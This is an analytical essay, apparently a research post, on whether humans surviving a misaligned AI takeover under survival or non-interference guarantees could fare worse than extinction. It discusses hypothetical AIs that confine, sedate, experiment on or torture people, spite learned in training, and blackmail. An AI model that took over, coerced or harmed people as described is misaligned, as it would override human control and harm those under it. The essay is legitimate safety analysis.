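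Permanent sedation, the most extreme form of confinement, would fully satisfy the guarantee. A person who never wakes again has no more experiences than a dead person, so if only experience matters, permanent sedation is about equivalent to extinction. Someone who cares about dignity might rank it slightly lower than extinction, and someone who thinks the AI might one day wake people up would rank it higher.

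### Experimentation

An AI might experiment on people to get information. Gloor expected a superintelligence to run simulations of evolution to study human psychology, or to estimate what aliens are like and what they value. These simulations might be detailed enough to contain minds that suffer. Living people could serve some of the same purposes. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), suggests that an AI only somewhat more capable than humans might use them for labor, to model human behavior, or as parts of systems it can't yet build from scratch.

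The AI's goal affects how much of this research it would do. In Gloor's analysis, an AI that always wants more paperclips has reason to limit the resources it uses for anything else, while one that only wants to protect a single paperclip has almost no other use for its resources and can do endless precautionary research. An AI with modest ambitions may therefore be more dangerous to the humans it keeps.

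A survival guarantee permits nearly all of this. It rules out only experiments that bring the number of living people below *n*, so an AI could run even lethal experiments if it replaced the subjects. Gloor argued that without an explicit preference against suffering, "even the slightest benefit" to an AI's objectives would lead it to create suffering minds. The same reasoning applies to people already under its control. If an experiment works slightly better without anesthetic, neither *U* nor the headcount gives the AI a reason to use any.

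Many experiments would be harmless. An AI that wanted to know how people behave in ordinary life would have reason to give them ordinary lives, and the subjects might never notice the experiment. Painful experiments would most clearly lead to a state worse than death, because the AI has no incentive to remove pain that the results depend on. But the colony in the table could be better than extinction on some ethical views if, for example, the AI hurt one resident in a thousand and left the others in comfort.

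### Degraded lives

The table leaves out many arrangements between a crowded shelter at 10 and sedation at 2. An AI could save resources by feeding people less, treating fewer of their illnesses, or teaching them nothing. It could also breed or edit them to be smaller and more docile.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, worries that a machine built to satisfy human preferences might gradually mold them into preferences that are easier to satisfy. An AI with only a survival guarantee has no such reason to change people, because satisfied people count the same as miserable ones. In the table, it wouldn't spend the extra 2 units to make the shelter's residents content unless contentment saved more than 2 units elsewhere, perhaps because contented people need fewer guards. It would use terror instead if that kept order with fewer units.

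Whether the contented residents are better off than the dead depends on what welfare is. They are doing well if it depends on how they feel, but judged by what they wanted before the change, they may have lost everything that mattered to them. Some of them would count as dead in Greenblatt's estimates, even though they count as alive under the guarantee.

The guarantee also permits a great deal of killing. *N*(*x*) is the number of people alive, so an AI could kill people once they became old or took too many resources to support, as long as it raised replacements. It would also have a reason to look for whatever qualifies as a living human and takes the fewest resources to maintain. If the definition covers a permanently unconscious body on a ventilator, a warehouse of such bodies would satisfy the guarantee. A stricter definition could exclude these bodies and require the same individuals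 to go on living, but living longer is no improvement for people whose lives are terrible.

Degraded lives can be far above the benchmark. Most people in history went hungry at times and had no effective medicine, and presumably most of them still preferred living to dying. But nothing in the guarantee stops the decline at that point. The AI treats each further saving the same way, whether it removes a luxury or the last thing that made someone's life bearable.

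### Farmed chickens

Humans already keep another species alive in enormous numbers without making its welfare the main goal. *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) estimates that 22.7 billion chickens are alive at one time, compared with roughly 1.5 billion of the most abundant wild bird. *Utilizing Flaxseed as an Antimicrobial Alternative in Chickens* gives a newer figure of 27 billion for all poultry, most of them broilers, which are chickens raised for meat.

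If someone had given humanity a value that required at least a billion living chickens, humanity would now be meeting it more than twenty times over, even though it slaughters more than 65 billion meat chickens a year, because hatcheries keep replacing them. These chickens live for five to seven weeks, while their wild ancestor, the red jungle fowl, lives for three to eleven years in captivity.

Breeders selected broilers for fast growth, efficient use of feed and a high yield of meat. A chicken now reaches 2.5 kilograms in 38 days, compared with 63 days in the 1960s, according to *A comparison of fast growing broiler chickens with a slower-growing breed type*. The faster growth also brought lameness, which nobody intended. *Welfare of broilers on farm* connects rapid growth and heavy breast muscle to weak legs and heart disease, and describes birds that spend most of their time sitting or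 lying on litter that burns their skin. In one study that Bennett and colleagues cite, keeping broilers alive until nine weeks instead of five raised their mortality sevenfold.

Farmers score how well a bird walks from 0, for a normal gait, to 5, for a bird that can't walk. Researchers think birds that score 3 or higher are probably in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler* reports that lame birds choose feed that contains painkillers, and that they walk better when given painkillers. *Slow and steady wins the race* cites surveys that found scores of 3 or higher in 30% of birds in Denmark and in 57% across the Netherlands, Britain, Belgium and Italy. It also warns that most of the data are old and that breeding companies do select against leg disorders.

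Chickens fit the optimization argument quite well, including the claim that welfare doesn't fall all the way to its minimum. *Lameness and its relationship with health and production measures in broiler chickens* notes that lameness also costs farmers money, since lame birds grow less and farmers have to cull some of them. Farmers therefore have a reason to prevent lameness until prevention costs more than it saves.

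The farming analogy has limits. Farmers keep chickens because they can't make meat as cheaply without them, whereas a very capable AI would probably have no such need for humans. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering* makes this its central point, and concludes that a more capable misaligned AI would cause less suffering because it would kill people quickly and build whatever it wanted from scratch. A survival guarantee prevents the quick killing and obliges the AI to keep people after they have stopped being useful, although sedation or shelter that takes few resources then seems likelier than anything resembling a farm.

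Chickens also have human allies, and in this respect the analogy is too optimistic. Pressure from welfare organizations led several major companies to sign the European Chicken Commitment, a pledge that by 2026 they would buy only chickens raised to higher standards. After a takeover, there might be no outside group strong enough to put similar pressure on an AI.

Humans also understand captivity and can plan an escape, so they might suffer more than chickens and would be harder to guard. Chickens can't tell anyone whether they would rather be dead. Their case is therefore poor evidence that survivors would fall below the extinction benchmark, but good evidence that a population can be huge and secure for decades while many of its members live badly.

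### Permitted does not mean chosen

The AI chose the research colony only because the table gave it a cost of −5. If that cost had been +5, the AI would have chosen sedation instead, and if the other options had had different costs, it might have chosen the decent habitat. Showing that the guarantee permits an outcome therefore doesn't show that the outcome is likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that these outcomes are unlikely. They describe their list of ways to care badly about humans as examples, not predictions. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of their supplement, they call survival scenarios niche and think it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone. But that judgment is about whether an AI would keep people alive at all. It gives little guidance on what an AI with a working guarantee would do, since the guarantee already rules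 out killing everyone.

A better version of the objection is that developers train AI systems on human writing, in which people who want to keep someone alive usually also want that person to be well. An AI that learned to value survival would probably also learn to value wellbeing to some extent, so training might almost never produce the bare guarantee in the table. This seems right to me, but incomplete.

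In that case, though, the concern for people's well-being protects them, and developers who rely on it are relying on more than a survival guarantee.

Developers also can't fill in the cost column in advance. A fallback matters only if they have failed to control *U*, so they need one that rules out bad outcomes across a wide range of possible goals. The AI in the table runs the colony because the results are useful, not out of malice, so the example is consistent with Greenblatt's view that an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people or do something comparably bad to them.

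If an AI had certain goals, a guarantee of survival alone would be enough. Greenblatt mentions AIs that might not want rapid industrial expansion, perhaps because they intrinsically dislike change. For an AI like that, leaving the Earth intact could be the least demanding option in the table, and people might live much as they do now. Greenblatt adds that it could still kill them as a side effect of its other activities, a danger that a survival guarantee would address.

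## What a guarantee of non-interference permits

A non-interference target rules out most of what made a survival guarantee dangerous. An AI that has to leave people alone can't experiment on them, sedate them, edit them to be more docile or force them into a shelter. Of the six ways of keeping people alive in the earlier table, only the intact Earth clearly meets the target. The target also doesn't require the AI to know what people want, which is an advantage in a fallback for when developers have failed to teach it that.

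But an intact Earth required 1,000 units, more than any other option in the table. An AI will choose the option that requires the fewest units among those its own version of the rule allows, so the outcome depends heavily on exactly what counts as interference.

### Compared with what, and with which things?

The AI interferes when it makes a difference to something protected. To detect interference, it needs a *baseline*, meaning the course of events it compares its actions with, and a *boundary* around whatever it has to leave alone.

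Suppose an AI has run a country's water supply for twenty years, the human engineers have all retired, and the AI stops running it. Whether the AI has interfered with anyone depends on the baseline used to define interference.

| Baseline | Is stopping the water interference? |
|---|---|
| The world just before the AI stopped | Yes, because the taps worked |
| The world if the AI does nothing from now on | No, because doing nothing is what the AI did |
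| The world if the AI had never existed | Probably, because people would have kept their own engineers |

None of these baselines works in every case. Under the first, any later change would count as a departure, including changes people make themselves. The second allows an AI to abandon people who have come to rely on it. The third requires a history that nobody can reconstruct after a few decades.

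Choosing the boundary raises a similar problem. If it is a person's skin, an AI could enclose the sun and leave people to freeze without crossing the boundary. If it includes the atmosphere, almost everything crosses it. A comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) asks whether the carbon dioxide in one person's breath violates another person's boundary, and finds no single rule for how much of a toxin is too much.

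### Critch's boundaries and davidad's hypothesis

In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tries to make the idea of a boundary precise. He describes it as a layer that separates a living system from its environment, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a yard or a national border. Critch thinks boundaries could also help supply the baseline. In bargaining theory, a fair deal depends on what each side would get if the talks failed. Critch points out that this fallback is stable only if something protects it, such as a home that each person can return to. The idea works for two neighbors whose homes can support them, but after a takeover it would give humans a useful baseline only if their side of the boundary contained enough to live on.

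In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch turns the idea into mathematics. The world consists of an environment *E*, the system's interior *V*, and a boundary with two parts. The passive part *P* carries influence inward, as the senses do, and the active part *A* carries it outward, as actions do. The leakage into the system at each step, which Critch calls infiltration, is

*I*(*V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*)

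where the primes mark the next moment. The quantity *I* is conditional mutual information. It measures how much knowing the environment improves a prediction of the person's interior and actions, once the predictor already knows *V*, *A* and *P*. If the world reaches a person only through *P*, infiltration is zero. A device that rewired someone's neurons from a distance would raise it, but an ordinary conversation would not. An empty cupboard presumably wouldn't either, although Critch separately requires a "sufficiently hospitable" environment for the system to survive.

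David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, hoped to build a safety standard from this work. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad proposed the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, which concerns a set of rules that people can understand. Each possible future scores zero on a rule it doesn't violate and a negative number on a rule it does. The hypothesis is that, for some such set, keeping the scores near zero is feasible and would make humanity very probably safe. The rules would demand much less than the whole of human values but more than "don't kill everyone". In simpler terms, *Safety First* says that avoiding extinction, s-risks and other actively bad outcomes may be separable from getting everything people want.

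If boundaries alone were enough for this, a non-interference target wouldn't need a floor against suffering. But davidad agreed in the 2024 dialogue that they are not enough, and that clean air and water would need separate rules. An earlier sketch by davidad, quoted in *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, already had a second term. It describes a "night watchman" AI that gives its citizens basic security and otherwise stays out of their lives. Its goal can be written as

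*U* = the lowest value, over all citizens *i*, of min(*b*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)

Here *b*ᵢ is zero if nobody violates citizen *i*'s boundaries and negative otherwise, and *r*ᵢ is zero unless the citizen falls short of a baseline of natural resources. Because the score is a minimum, it protects each person separately, as an anti-suffering floor would. But the formula measures only intrusion and resources, and a person can be miserable even with enough resources and no intrusion. Cancer, for example, develops inside the boundary, so davidad's rules would probably do nothing about it.

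A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asked davidad whether specific acts would violate a person's boundary. By davidad's definition, an act does so if it makes the usual model of how the outside world affects that person less accurate. Talking to someone doesn't, because the model already includes hearing, but a sound that damages the body does. Withholding a cure from a dying person is "definitely not" a violation. Destroying all of someone's food without touching them is "almost surely not" one, which is why davidad would add positive goals such as food, water and a breathable atmosphere. On advertising, davidad answered "maybe", and called psychological harm a weak point of the concept. As one remedy, davidad suggested forbidding superhuman systems from communicating with people at all.

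All this was meant for an AI under human control, whose plans people would check against a formal model of the world before it acted. A fallback for a misaligned AI would have to work without those checks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the British government program that davidad used to lead, has shifted toward general mathematical tools for AI assurance. Their early applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

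### What people do to one another

A rule about what the AI does to people doesn't limit what people do to each other. In one of Gloor's scenarios, the creators of the first superintelligence have it give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Some of these people enjoy seeing others hurt. This AI is controlled rather than misaligned, and it gives people far more than a non-interference target requires. But the scenario shows how much suffering can occur under an AI that never harms anyone itself.

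Under a guarantee of non-interference, a few cruel rulers could easily create an s-risk, even if everyone else governed kindly. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, or roughly one for every two people now alive. If one person in 100,000 were a torturer and each had an average share, torturers would rule the equivalent of 40,000 galaxies. If the AI also defended each ruler's territory, the outcome would be even worse, because nobody could rescue the victims.

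The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes a case in which humans get fewer resources and the AI has no generosity. The AI decides it can't spare much matter for humans, so it digitizes everyone's brain, puts the uploads in a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first uploads to master that environment become dictators of "some lonely clump of computers" until the stars die out. Scanning people without their consent would violate most versions of non-interference, but everything afterward could comply. On Earth, dictators grow old, and their neighbors and subjects can fight back. Someone who controlled the software that everyone else ran on might face none of these limits, and could perhaps prevent the victims from dying.

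The obvious fix is for the AI to protect people from one another. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) describes one such AI, which would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and would try to stop any regime from using AI to make itself permanent. If a country prepared to invade another, the AI would warn it that the invasion would fail and, if necessary, destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. National governments would still handle individual murders.

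Such an AI might well prevent the uploaded dictatorship, but it isn't leaving people alone. It has to watch them, judge which uses of power are legitimate and sometimes use force. Developers who wanted this in a fallback would have to instill a duty to protect as well as a prohibition, and get the limits of that duty right. One commenter on Neyman's proposal worried about propaganda, where the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence is much less clear than in an invasion.

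Settling for non-interference also raises an older philosophical worry. William D'Alessandro has pointed people working on boundaries to the literature that contrasts non-interference with *non-domination*. By the standard of non-domination, a slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start at any time. Humans living under an AI that ignored them would be in much the same position. Their lives need not be unpleasant, but they would have no protection if the AI's idea of interference changed.

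### Support that the AI withdraws

A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* described a larger version of the water example. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. Humanity dies out, even though the AI has arguably respected everyone's boundaries.

One reply was that an AI that had promised to support people would be stealing from them if it stopped, because they had planned their lives around the promise. This seems fair where there was a promise, but people could come to depend on AI systems gradually, without any agreement, and the AI that took over might not be the one that had made the promise.

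Extending the boundary to property doesn't fully solve the problem either. A commenter in the discussion with davidad noted that most people don't own the farms that produce their food. An AI could leave every farm and kitchen untouched and still cause a famine by stopping the trucks it runs between them.

If support were withdrawn and everyone starved, the outcome would probably be worse than the extinction benchmark, which assumes a quick death. If some people relearned farming in time, their descendants might live roughly as people did before industry, and most of them would presumably be glad to be alive. So withdrawing support can be a catastrophe for those who live through it and still lead to a future better than extinction.

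### Minds with no baseline

A newly created mind has no earlier state to compare it with. If an AI builds a simulated person who is in agony from the first moment, the agony is part of that person's interior, and the AI hasn't disturbed anything that already existed. Gloor worried that even an AI with the values its creators intended might ignore minds that seem strange or can't speak up, such as animals in a simulation of evolution.

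Another comment on *Agent membranes* showed how people could exploit this gap. In the example, Bob wants to hurt Steve but can't touch him, so he creates minds that Steve would care about and tortures them without telling him. Nothing crosses Steve's boundary. The commenter concluded that Steve has still been harmed, which is true only if something a person never learns about can be bad for them. But the torture certainly harms the created minds.

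Suffering minds that the AI would create whether or not humanity survives still don't affect the comparison with extinction, but those that people create do, because quick extinction would have prevented them.

Developers could extend protection to every mind from its first moment. This would stop anyone from torturing a simulated person who had started out well, but it wouldn't help a mind whose creator had built misery into it. To protect that mind too, the rule would have to state how good a life must be at the start, which would be a floor against suffering.

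### Walls that touch nobody

According to davidad, sealing someone inside a house with concrete "probably" violates their boundary, because people can normally walk out to the nearby streets. But if the person is already a prisoner, adding more concrete makes no difference and so isn't a new violation.

Both parts of this answer leave room for an AI that would save resources by confining people. It could build its wall a hundred miles away, where it would hardly affect anyone's daily trips. If the model of normal life kept updating, the AI could also move the wall inward slowly. Children born inside a wall have never traveled beyond it, so their normal range is smaller than their grandparents' was. Suppose a 5% loss of territory per generation is too small to count as a violation. After 30 generations, people would have about 21% of the original area without a violation ever being recorded.

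Many people have lived contentedly on islands they never left, but a wall makes the other failures harder to survive, because people can't flee a tyrant or look for water elsewhere if their supply stops.

### The case for leaving people alone

Despite these failures, there is a strong argument for non-interference. Most people alive today seem to find life worth living, and very few English adults have health that scores below zero on the EQ-5D. If an AI took the rest of the universe and left the Earth as it was, people would begin well above the extinction benchmark. They would keep their families, friendships and plans, and could still notice what was going wrong and try to fix it. Nobody would have to define a good life for the AI, because people would keep working that out for themselves.

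*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason to expect this to last. Unlike a chicken farmer, a technologically mature AI would gain nothing from using its captives, so it wouldn't make their lives worse as a by-product. The essay also argues that a superintelligence could optimize the world without coercing anyone. People follow the laws of physics in every detail but still make their own decisions, and an AI that valued non-coercion could likewise let weaker minds make their own choices. However, the essay assumes that the AI cares at least slightly about humanity's welfare. An AI that aimed only at non-interference would lack that concern, so it would have no reason to step in when people were harming one another.

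The environment also has to remain intact, because today's welfare depends on sunlight, a stable climate, harvests and the machinery people can no longer do without. A boundary drawn at the skin protects none of these, so the argument works only with a much wider boundary or with guarantees like davidad's. The argument also covers only human welfare. Farmed animals would go on living as they do now, and someone who gives their suffering enough weight might not rank even today's world above the benchmark.

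People need some room to grow if they are to improve their lives, but even a fixed allotment of land and energy would allow better medicine, wiser institutions and more interesting art. It would eventually limit how many people could live and how long civilization could last, but those limits alone don't push anyone below the benchmark. It is harder to define humanity's share. An AI could take all the unclaimed resources in space without taking anything that anyone owned. One commenter on Neyman's proposal suggested that the baseline on Earth could be present property rights without war, but saw no similar answer for those resources.

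Finally, the average person's welfare today is a good guide to the future only if no person or group gains a monopoly of force. At present, governments and armies limit one another, and even a terrible regime can lose a war or fall apart. If one group gained control of advanced weapons or of the computers that everyone else lived on, an AI that stayed out of human affairs would let it rule indefinitely.

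An AI would probably make at least one exception for itself, to stop people from building a rival superintelligence. It might confiscate advanced chips and watch anyone who could make more. That would make a human dictator with superhuman weapons less likely, but it wouldn't stop ordinary tyranny. It could also hold back much of the technology people would need to improve their own lives.

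## How likely bad survival is, and what could cause it

A survival guarantee and a non-interference target both permit lives worse than death. How much this matters depends on how often misaligned AIs would cause such lives. That situation has never occurred, so all the available numbers are guesses, and most concern how many people would die. Few writers have tried to estimate how the survivors would live.

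### What the fatality estimates leave out

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research break the guesses down by cause of death. All of the figures are conditional on misaligned AIs having already taken over.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically altered | 8% | 4% |
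| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

Greenblatt's estimate of the risk from industrial expansion starts from an 85% chance that the AIs are at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive. He sees about a 20% chance that a slight motivation would not be enough to save humans, perhaps because the AIs are impatient or are racing one another. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AIs have this motivation and that it is enough. He then lowers the risk somewhat further, because the motivation might be much stronger or the AIs might not want to expand quickly.

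The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, close to Greenblatt's overall figure of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so his expected death toll across all cases is around half of everyone alive at the takeover.

The other half would not necessarily live well. The death figures include some of the worst kinds of survival, such as an AI rewiring people's brains to approve of it. A footnote adds that people who don't die could still meet fates as bad as death or worse, but Greenblatt doesn't estimate how likely that is. The closest figure is the 8% in the table, but it combines killing people with altering them, and some altered people might be content. The estimates also cover only people alive at the takeover, not anyone born in captivity afterward.

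### Dai and Christiano on tiny kindness and tiny cruelty

Christiano suggested that an AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to what weak agents want. Wei Dai asked why the AI wouldn't also have a trillionth's worth of other humanlike preferences, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies or exercising arbitrary power over others. From a purely selfish point of view, Dai might prefer that the AI kill everyone, partly because copies or simulations of Dai might live on elsewhere in the multiverse. Dai admitted to being very confused about the subject. Someone who expects death to be the end might need to face a worse prospect before preferring death.

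Christiano replied that he was disputing only the claim that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. He found it entirely plausible that an AI would care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want.

Dai worried that if a takeover meant a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a long and pleasant life, readers who otherwise expect to die of old age might reasonably prefer it to an indefinite pause in AI development. He therefore thought that "a 50% chance of killing everyone" was not alarming enough. Christiano considered it practically as alarming as a 95% chance, which puzzled Dai, since 95% is nearly twice as much. Christiano then said that, for him, losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying was roughly 70% as alarming as losing control with a 90% chance of dying.

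These reactions make more sense once the badness of survival is a variable. Let death have a badness of 1, and let living under the AI have a badness of *b*. If the chance of death is *p*, the expected badness is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*

If *b* is 0, a 95% chance of death is 1.9 times as bad as a 50% chance. If *b* is 1, the two are equally bad, and if *b* is greater than 1, meaning survival is worse than death, the 50% chance is worse. Christiano's 70% implies a *b* of about 0.3, assuming that alarm is proportional to expected badness. Dai feared that readers would assume a *b* near zero, when it might be greater than 1.

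Christiano also doubted that misaligned AI accounts for most s-risk, and wasn't even sure that misalignment makes s-risk more likely. There are other sources. Gloor distinguishes AIs that faithfully serve bad goals, such as one built by religious fundamentalists to punish sinners; near misses by careful developers; and AIs with goals that nobody intended. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) think people have overlooked uncontrolled AI that is successfully aligned with today's flawed values and spreads factory farming or locks in present practices.

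But Christiano's doubt is about where most s-risk comes from, and a fallback applies only after a misaligned AI has taken over. Even if human cruelty caused nine-tenths of all s-risk, the chance of terrible lives after such a takeover could still be high. S-risks also involve suffering on a cosmic scale, whereas Dai's selfish worry was about the fate of people now alive.

Christiano thought AI training put far less pressure toward spite on AIs than evolution put on humans, because it is hard to see what an AI would gain from spite during training. He expected any threats an AI made to be a tactic rather than an instinct. Dai suggested that spite might still arise if developers trained AIs in competition with one another or tried to teach an AI a sense of justice.

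Dai finally asked people to mention s-risks when they discuss misaligned AI, even if aligned AI carries as much of this risk, so that nobody imagines a small utopia after half of all takeovers. Another participant pointed out that a trillionth of kindness doesn't ensure a good life if the AI has stronger preferences about humans, and that people might survive because of bargains between AIs and other agents rather than kindness. Christiano agreed. His 50% estimate therefore covers only whether an AI takeover would avoid killing billions, not whether the survivors would be happy.

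### Distorted care

An AI's kindness could also go wrong without any cruelty. An AI with a weak preference for people getting what they want would have to decide what that meant, even before its other preferences reshaped it. Yudkowsky and Soares list some possibilities in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. The AI might grant every wish within a fixed energy limit, in which case humanity would end the first time anyone wished for its destruction. It might satisfy people's desire for revenge as readily as their desire for love. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them because they are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target, and that barely missing it would probably be catastrophic.

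Soares made the same case in reply to Greenblatt's estimates. He was glad they agreed that a rogue superintelligence would ruin the future and leave humans, at best, in something like the position of zoo animals. He expected an AI's weak preferences about humans to become distorted, and thought existing people probably wouldn't satisfy those preferences best. If they did, he doubted the result would be pleasant. He was also skeptical that AIs would preserve people to sell them to aliens, one of the possibilities Greenblatt takes seriously, and thought this would usually involve a step most people would call death.

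Another critic asked why only the benevolent faint preferences should count. If slight motivations decide what happens to the Earth, an AI might slightly prefer to make it as beautiful, law-abiding or economically productive as possible, and any of these might leave no room for people. Greenblatt answered that he had allowed for such motives, which are part of the 8% in the table. He considers them unlikely because an AI that reflected on its values would probably want something less specific than a particular condition for the humans now alive. He can reply that this reasoning doesn't count equally against kindness toward those humans, because kindness could follow from a general principle of respecting whatever agents exist, unlike a wish to remodel humans.

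Christiano replied to the distortion argument that helpers usually stop when the recipients hate the help. This deals with the most dramatic examples, but Soares was describing a slower failure. People's preferences aren't very consistent, so they might welcome each change an AI offered and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. He also asked whether an AI that satisfied preferences would let a baby grow up. One participant thought these problems were easy to avoid, since a helper who isn't sure how to help can leave the weaker creatures alone.

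The distortion argument gives good reason to doubt that survivors would flourish, but much weaker reason to think they would be better off dead. A world stuck with the values of the 2020s would be frustrating, but most people alive today don't seem to wish they were dead. Many zoo animals presumably have lives worth living. Of the futures that Yudkowsky and Soares list, only the world of fulfilled revenge and the dictatorship of uploads clearly contain many lives below the benchmark. One reader of Redwood Research's notes guessed that if any human-related goals survived in a misaligned AI, 99% of the time the result would be crude simulated humans praising the AI around the clock. The reader called the 99% made up. Those simulated humans might be quite happy, if they were conscious at all.

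### Near misses

In a near miss, developers understand the danger and try to give the AI good values, but make a mistake. In one of Gloor's examples, the AI's goal is to create as many humanlike beings as possible, in conditions that are supposed to be good for them but are bad because of an error. The AI fills the universe with these beings. Their misery is part of what it is trying to produce, so it would not stop producing it once it had learned or built everything it needed.

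The most extreme version is a sign error, in which the AI has an accurate measure of what people value and minimizes it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, has informally estimated the chance of this at 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. That is tiny compared with Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction, but a sign error would be so much worse than extinction that the risk is not obviously negligible.

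Subtler errors seem more likely. An AI could learn values that people hold but give some of them far too much weight. In Victorian London, some people opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams, which they thought mattered more than the pain. An AI that learned its values from them would know that childbirth hurts but might still oppose anesthesia.

One participant in these debates pictured the possible AIs as a landscape where height represents how good the outcome is. Most of it is a flat plain of AIs that simply kill everyone. AIs with the right values form a tall, sharp peak, and AIs that are almost right form a pit around it, far deeper than the peak is high. On this picture, progress in alignment can be dangerous for a while because it moves developers off the plain and toward the pit. A survival guarantee does the same, since it gives an AI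 one human value without the others that normally go with it.

There are two good objections to this picture. First, an AI that had learned even a rough version of human values would probably have learned that people hate to suffer, although it might misjudge which experiences count as suffering, especially in unfamiliar minds. Second, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that engineers skilled enough to load every human value except one would almost surely be skilled enough to stop the AI from acting before they had finished. If so, it might be rare for developers to be able to load most values but fail to notice that one was missing. The second objection is weaker against a deliberate fallback, because developers would turn to one when they didn't expect to load every value.

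### Minds as tools

Gloor thought that an AI with unintended goals would cause suffering mostly by accident, through things it built for other purposes. Sotala and Gloor (2017) explain in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* why workers built by such an AI might suffer. Pain evolved because it guides behavior, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI designing robots or software agents might use pain for the same reason.

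These workers might also feel very little pleasure. Sotala and Gloor discuss a psychological theory on which negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing in fear, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and relationships over time. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed for their jobs would have a use for the specific responses but perhaps not for play or exploration. It could therefore create an enormous population that sometimes suffers and is almost never happy.

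How much suffering an AI might create depends on what it takes to be conscious. It might create suffering on a huge scale without noticing if simple algorithms can suffer, but very little if suffering requires something as specific as a certain kind of self-model. People also disagree about whether misery is productive. Nick Bostrom warned that anxious or unhappy uploads might be the best workers, while the economist Robin Hanson expects hardworking uploads to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor cite the reply that people who cause suffering for profit are "not evil, just lazy", and drop cruel methods once they find more efficient ones. An AI would presumably be at least as quick to switch.

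The use of minds as tools is probably the most likely source of an s-risk after a takeover, because it requires no particular attitude toward humans and could follow from many different goals. It matters less for the choice between survival and extinction, because human survival affects this risk only if the AI uses the survivors themselves.

### Spite

Christiano's question about what an AI would gain from spite has some plausible answers. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines an agent as spiteful if it values frustrating others for its own sake, even if only under some conditions. The definition covers a general wish to harm others, vengefulness toward wrongdoers, and hostility toward a particular group. It excludes an agent that punishes others only because punishment works.

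Competition is the clearest way for training to reward spite. Suppose two AIs play a game in which either can give up one point to make the other lose three. This lowers its own score but increases its lead by two. Training discourages this move if developers keep the AIs with the highest scores, but rewards it if they keep whichever AI beats its opponent. In the second case, an AI that likes to see its opponents lose would do well.

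Spite can also get an agent better terms, because rivals would rather give in than fight an agent known to accept heavy losses for revenge. They may give in so reliably that the agent never has to carry out its revenge during training, in which case training never corrects a punishment that is far too harsh.

An AI might also copy spite from people, who often retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. The Center's post cites evidence that people taking revenge don't consciously think about deterrence, and sometimes act in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Finally, spite could arise from a failure to generalize properly. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behavior makes a model broadly hostile, makes this more credible.

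None of this shows that spite is likely. Christiano's point is strong for an AI that learns mainly by helping users, and much weaker for one that learns by defeating rivals. The Center's post leaves open how much of developers' actual training would favor spite. It also notes that an unconditional desire to do great harm to others is rare in people, while a desire to punish perceived wrongdoers is found almost everywhere. So if AIs acquire spite from people or through similar pressures, vengefulness seems more likely than sadism. An AI that had just fought humans for control could easily regard some of them as wrongdoers.

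A survival guarantee would make little difference to an AI that wanted its victims to suffer for a long time, since the AI would keep them alive anyway. The guarantee would make things worse if an AI wanted to frustrate people's preferences and would otherwise have been satisfied with killing them, because it could then look for another preference to frustrate.

### Threats carried out

An AI with no spite might torture people as a bargaining tactic if someone who cares about the victims has something to give up. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* imagines an aligned AI that protects humanity and a misaligned rival that blackmails it by threatening to hurt people. The rival might hurt some of them first to make the threat believable. Sotala and Gloor raise a similar possibility, in which an AI creates minds to use for blackmail. A blackmailer might have to prove that simulated minds are conscious,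 whereas everyone already accepts that living humans can suffer.

If a threat works, the blackmailer has no reason to carry it out. If it fails, torturing people uses up resources and gains the blackmailer nothing, unless it expects to make more threats later and needs a reputation for following through. So the worst outcomes require several powerful agents that deal with each other repeatedly, at least one that cares about humans, one willing to use threats, and a refusal to give in. After a takeover by a single AI, there may be nobody left on Earth to threaten. But Greenblatt thinks it very likely that powerful beings elsewhere care about things like human survival, and an AI might try to threaten them. He finds it unclear why anyone would want to kill one powerless group of humans or do something as bad to them, but he names threats as one possible reason and says they would probably lead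 to outcomes worse than death.

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* suggests that aligning just one AI could do net harm, because it would give other AIs a reason to torture people as blackmail. That seems too strong, since an aligned AI could also defend people, and one that reliably refused to give in would give blackmailers less reason to try. The essay also draws a comparison with Hernán Cortés, who raced rival Spaniards to conquer the Aztecs and used torture to break local resistance. AIs that competed for territory while human workers were still valuable might find torture useful in the same way, even if no AI cared about people.

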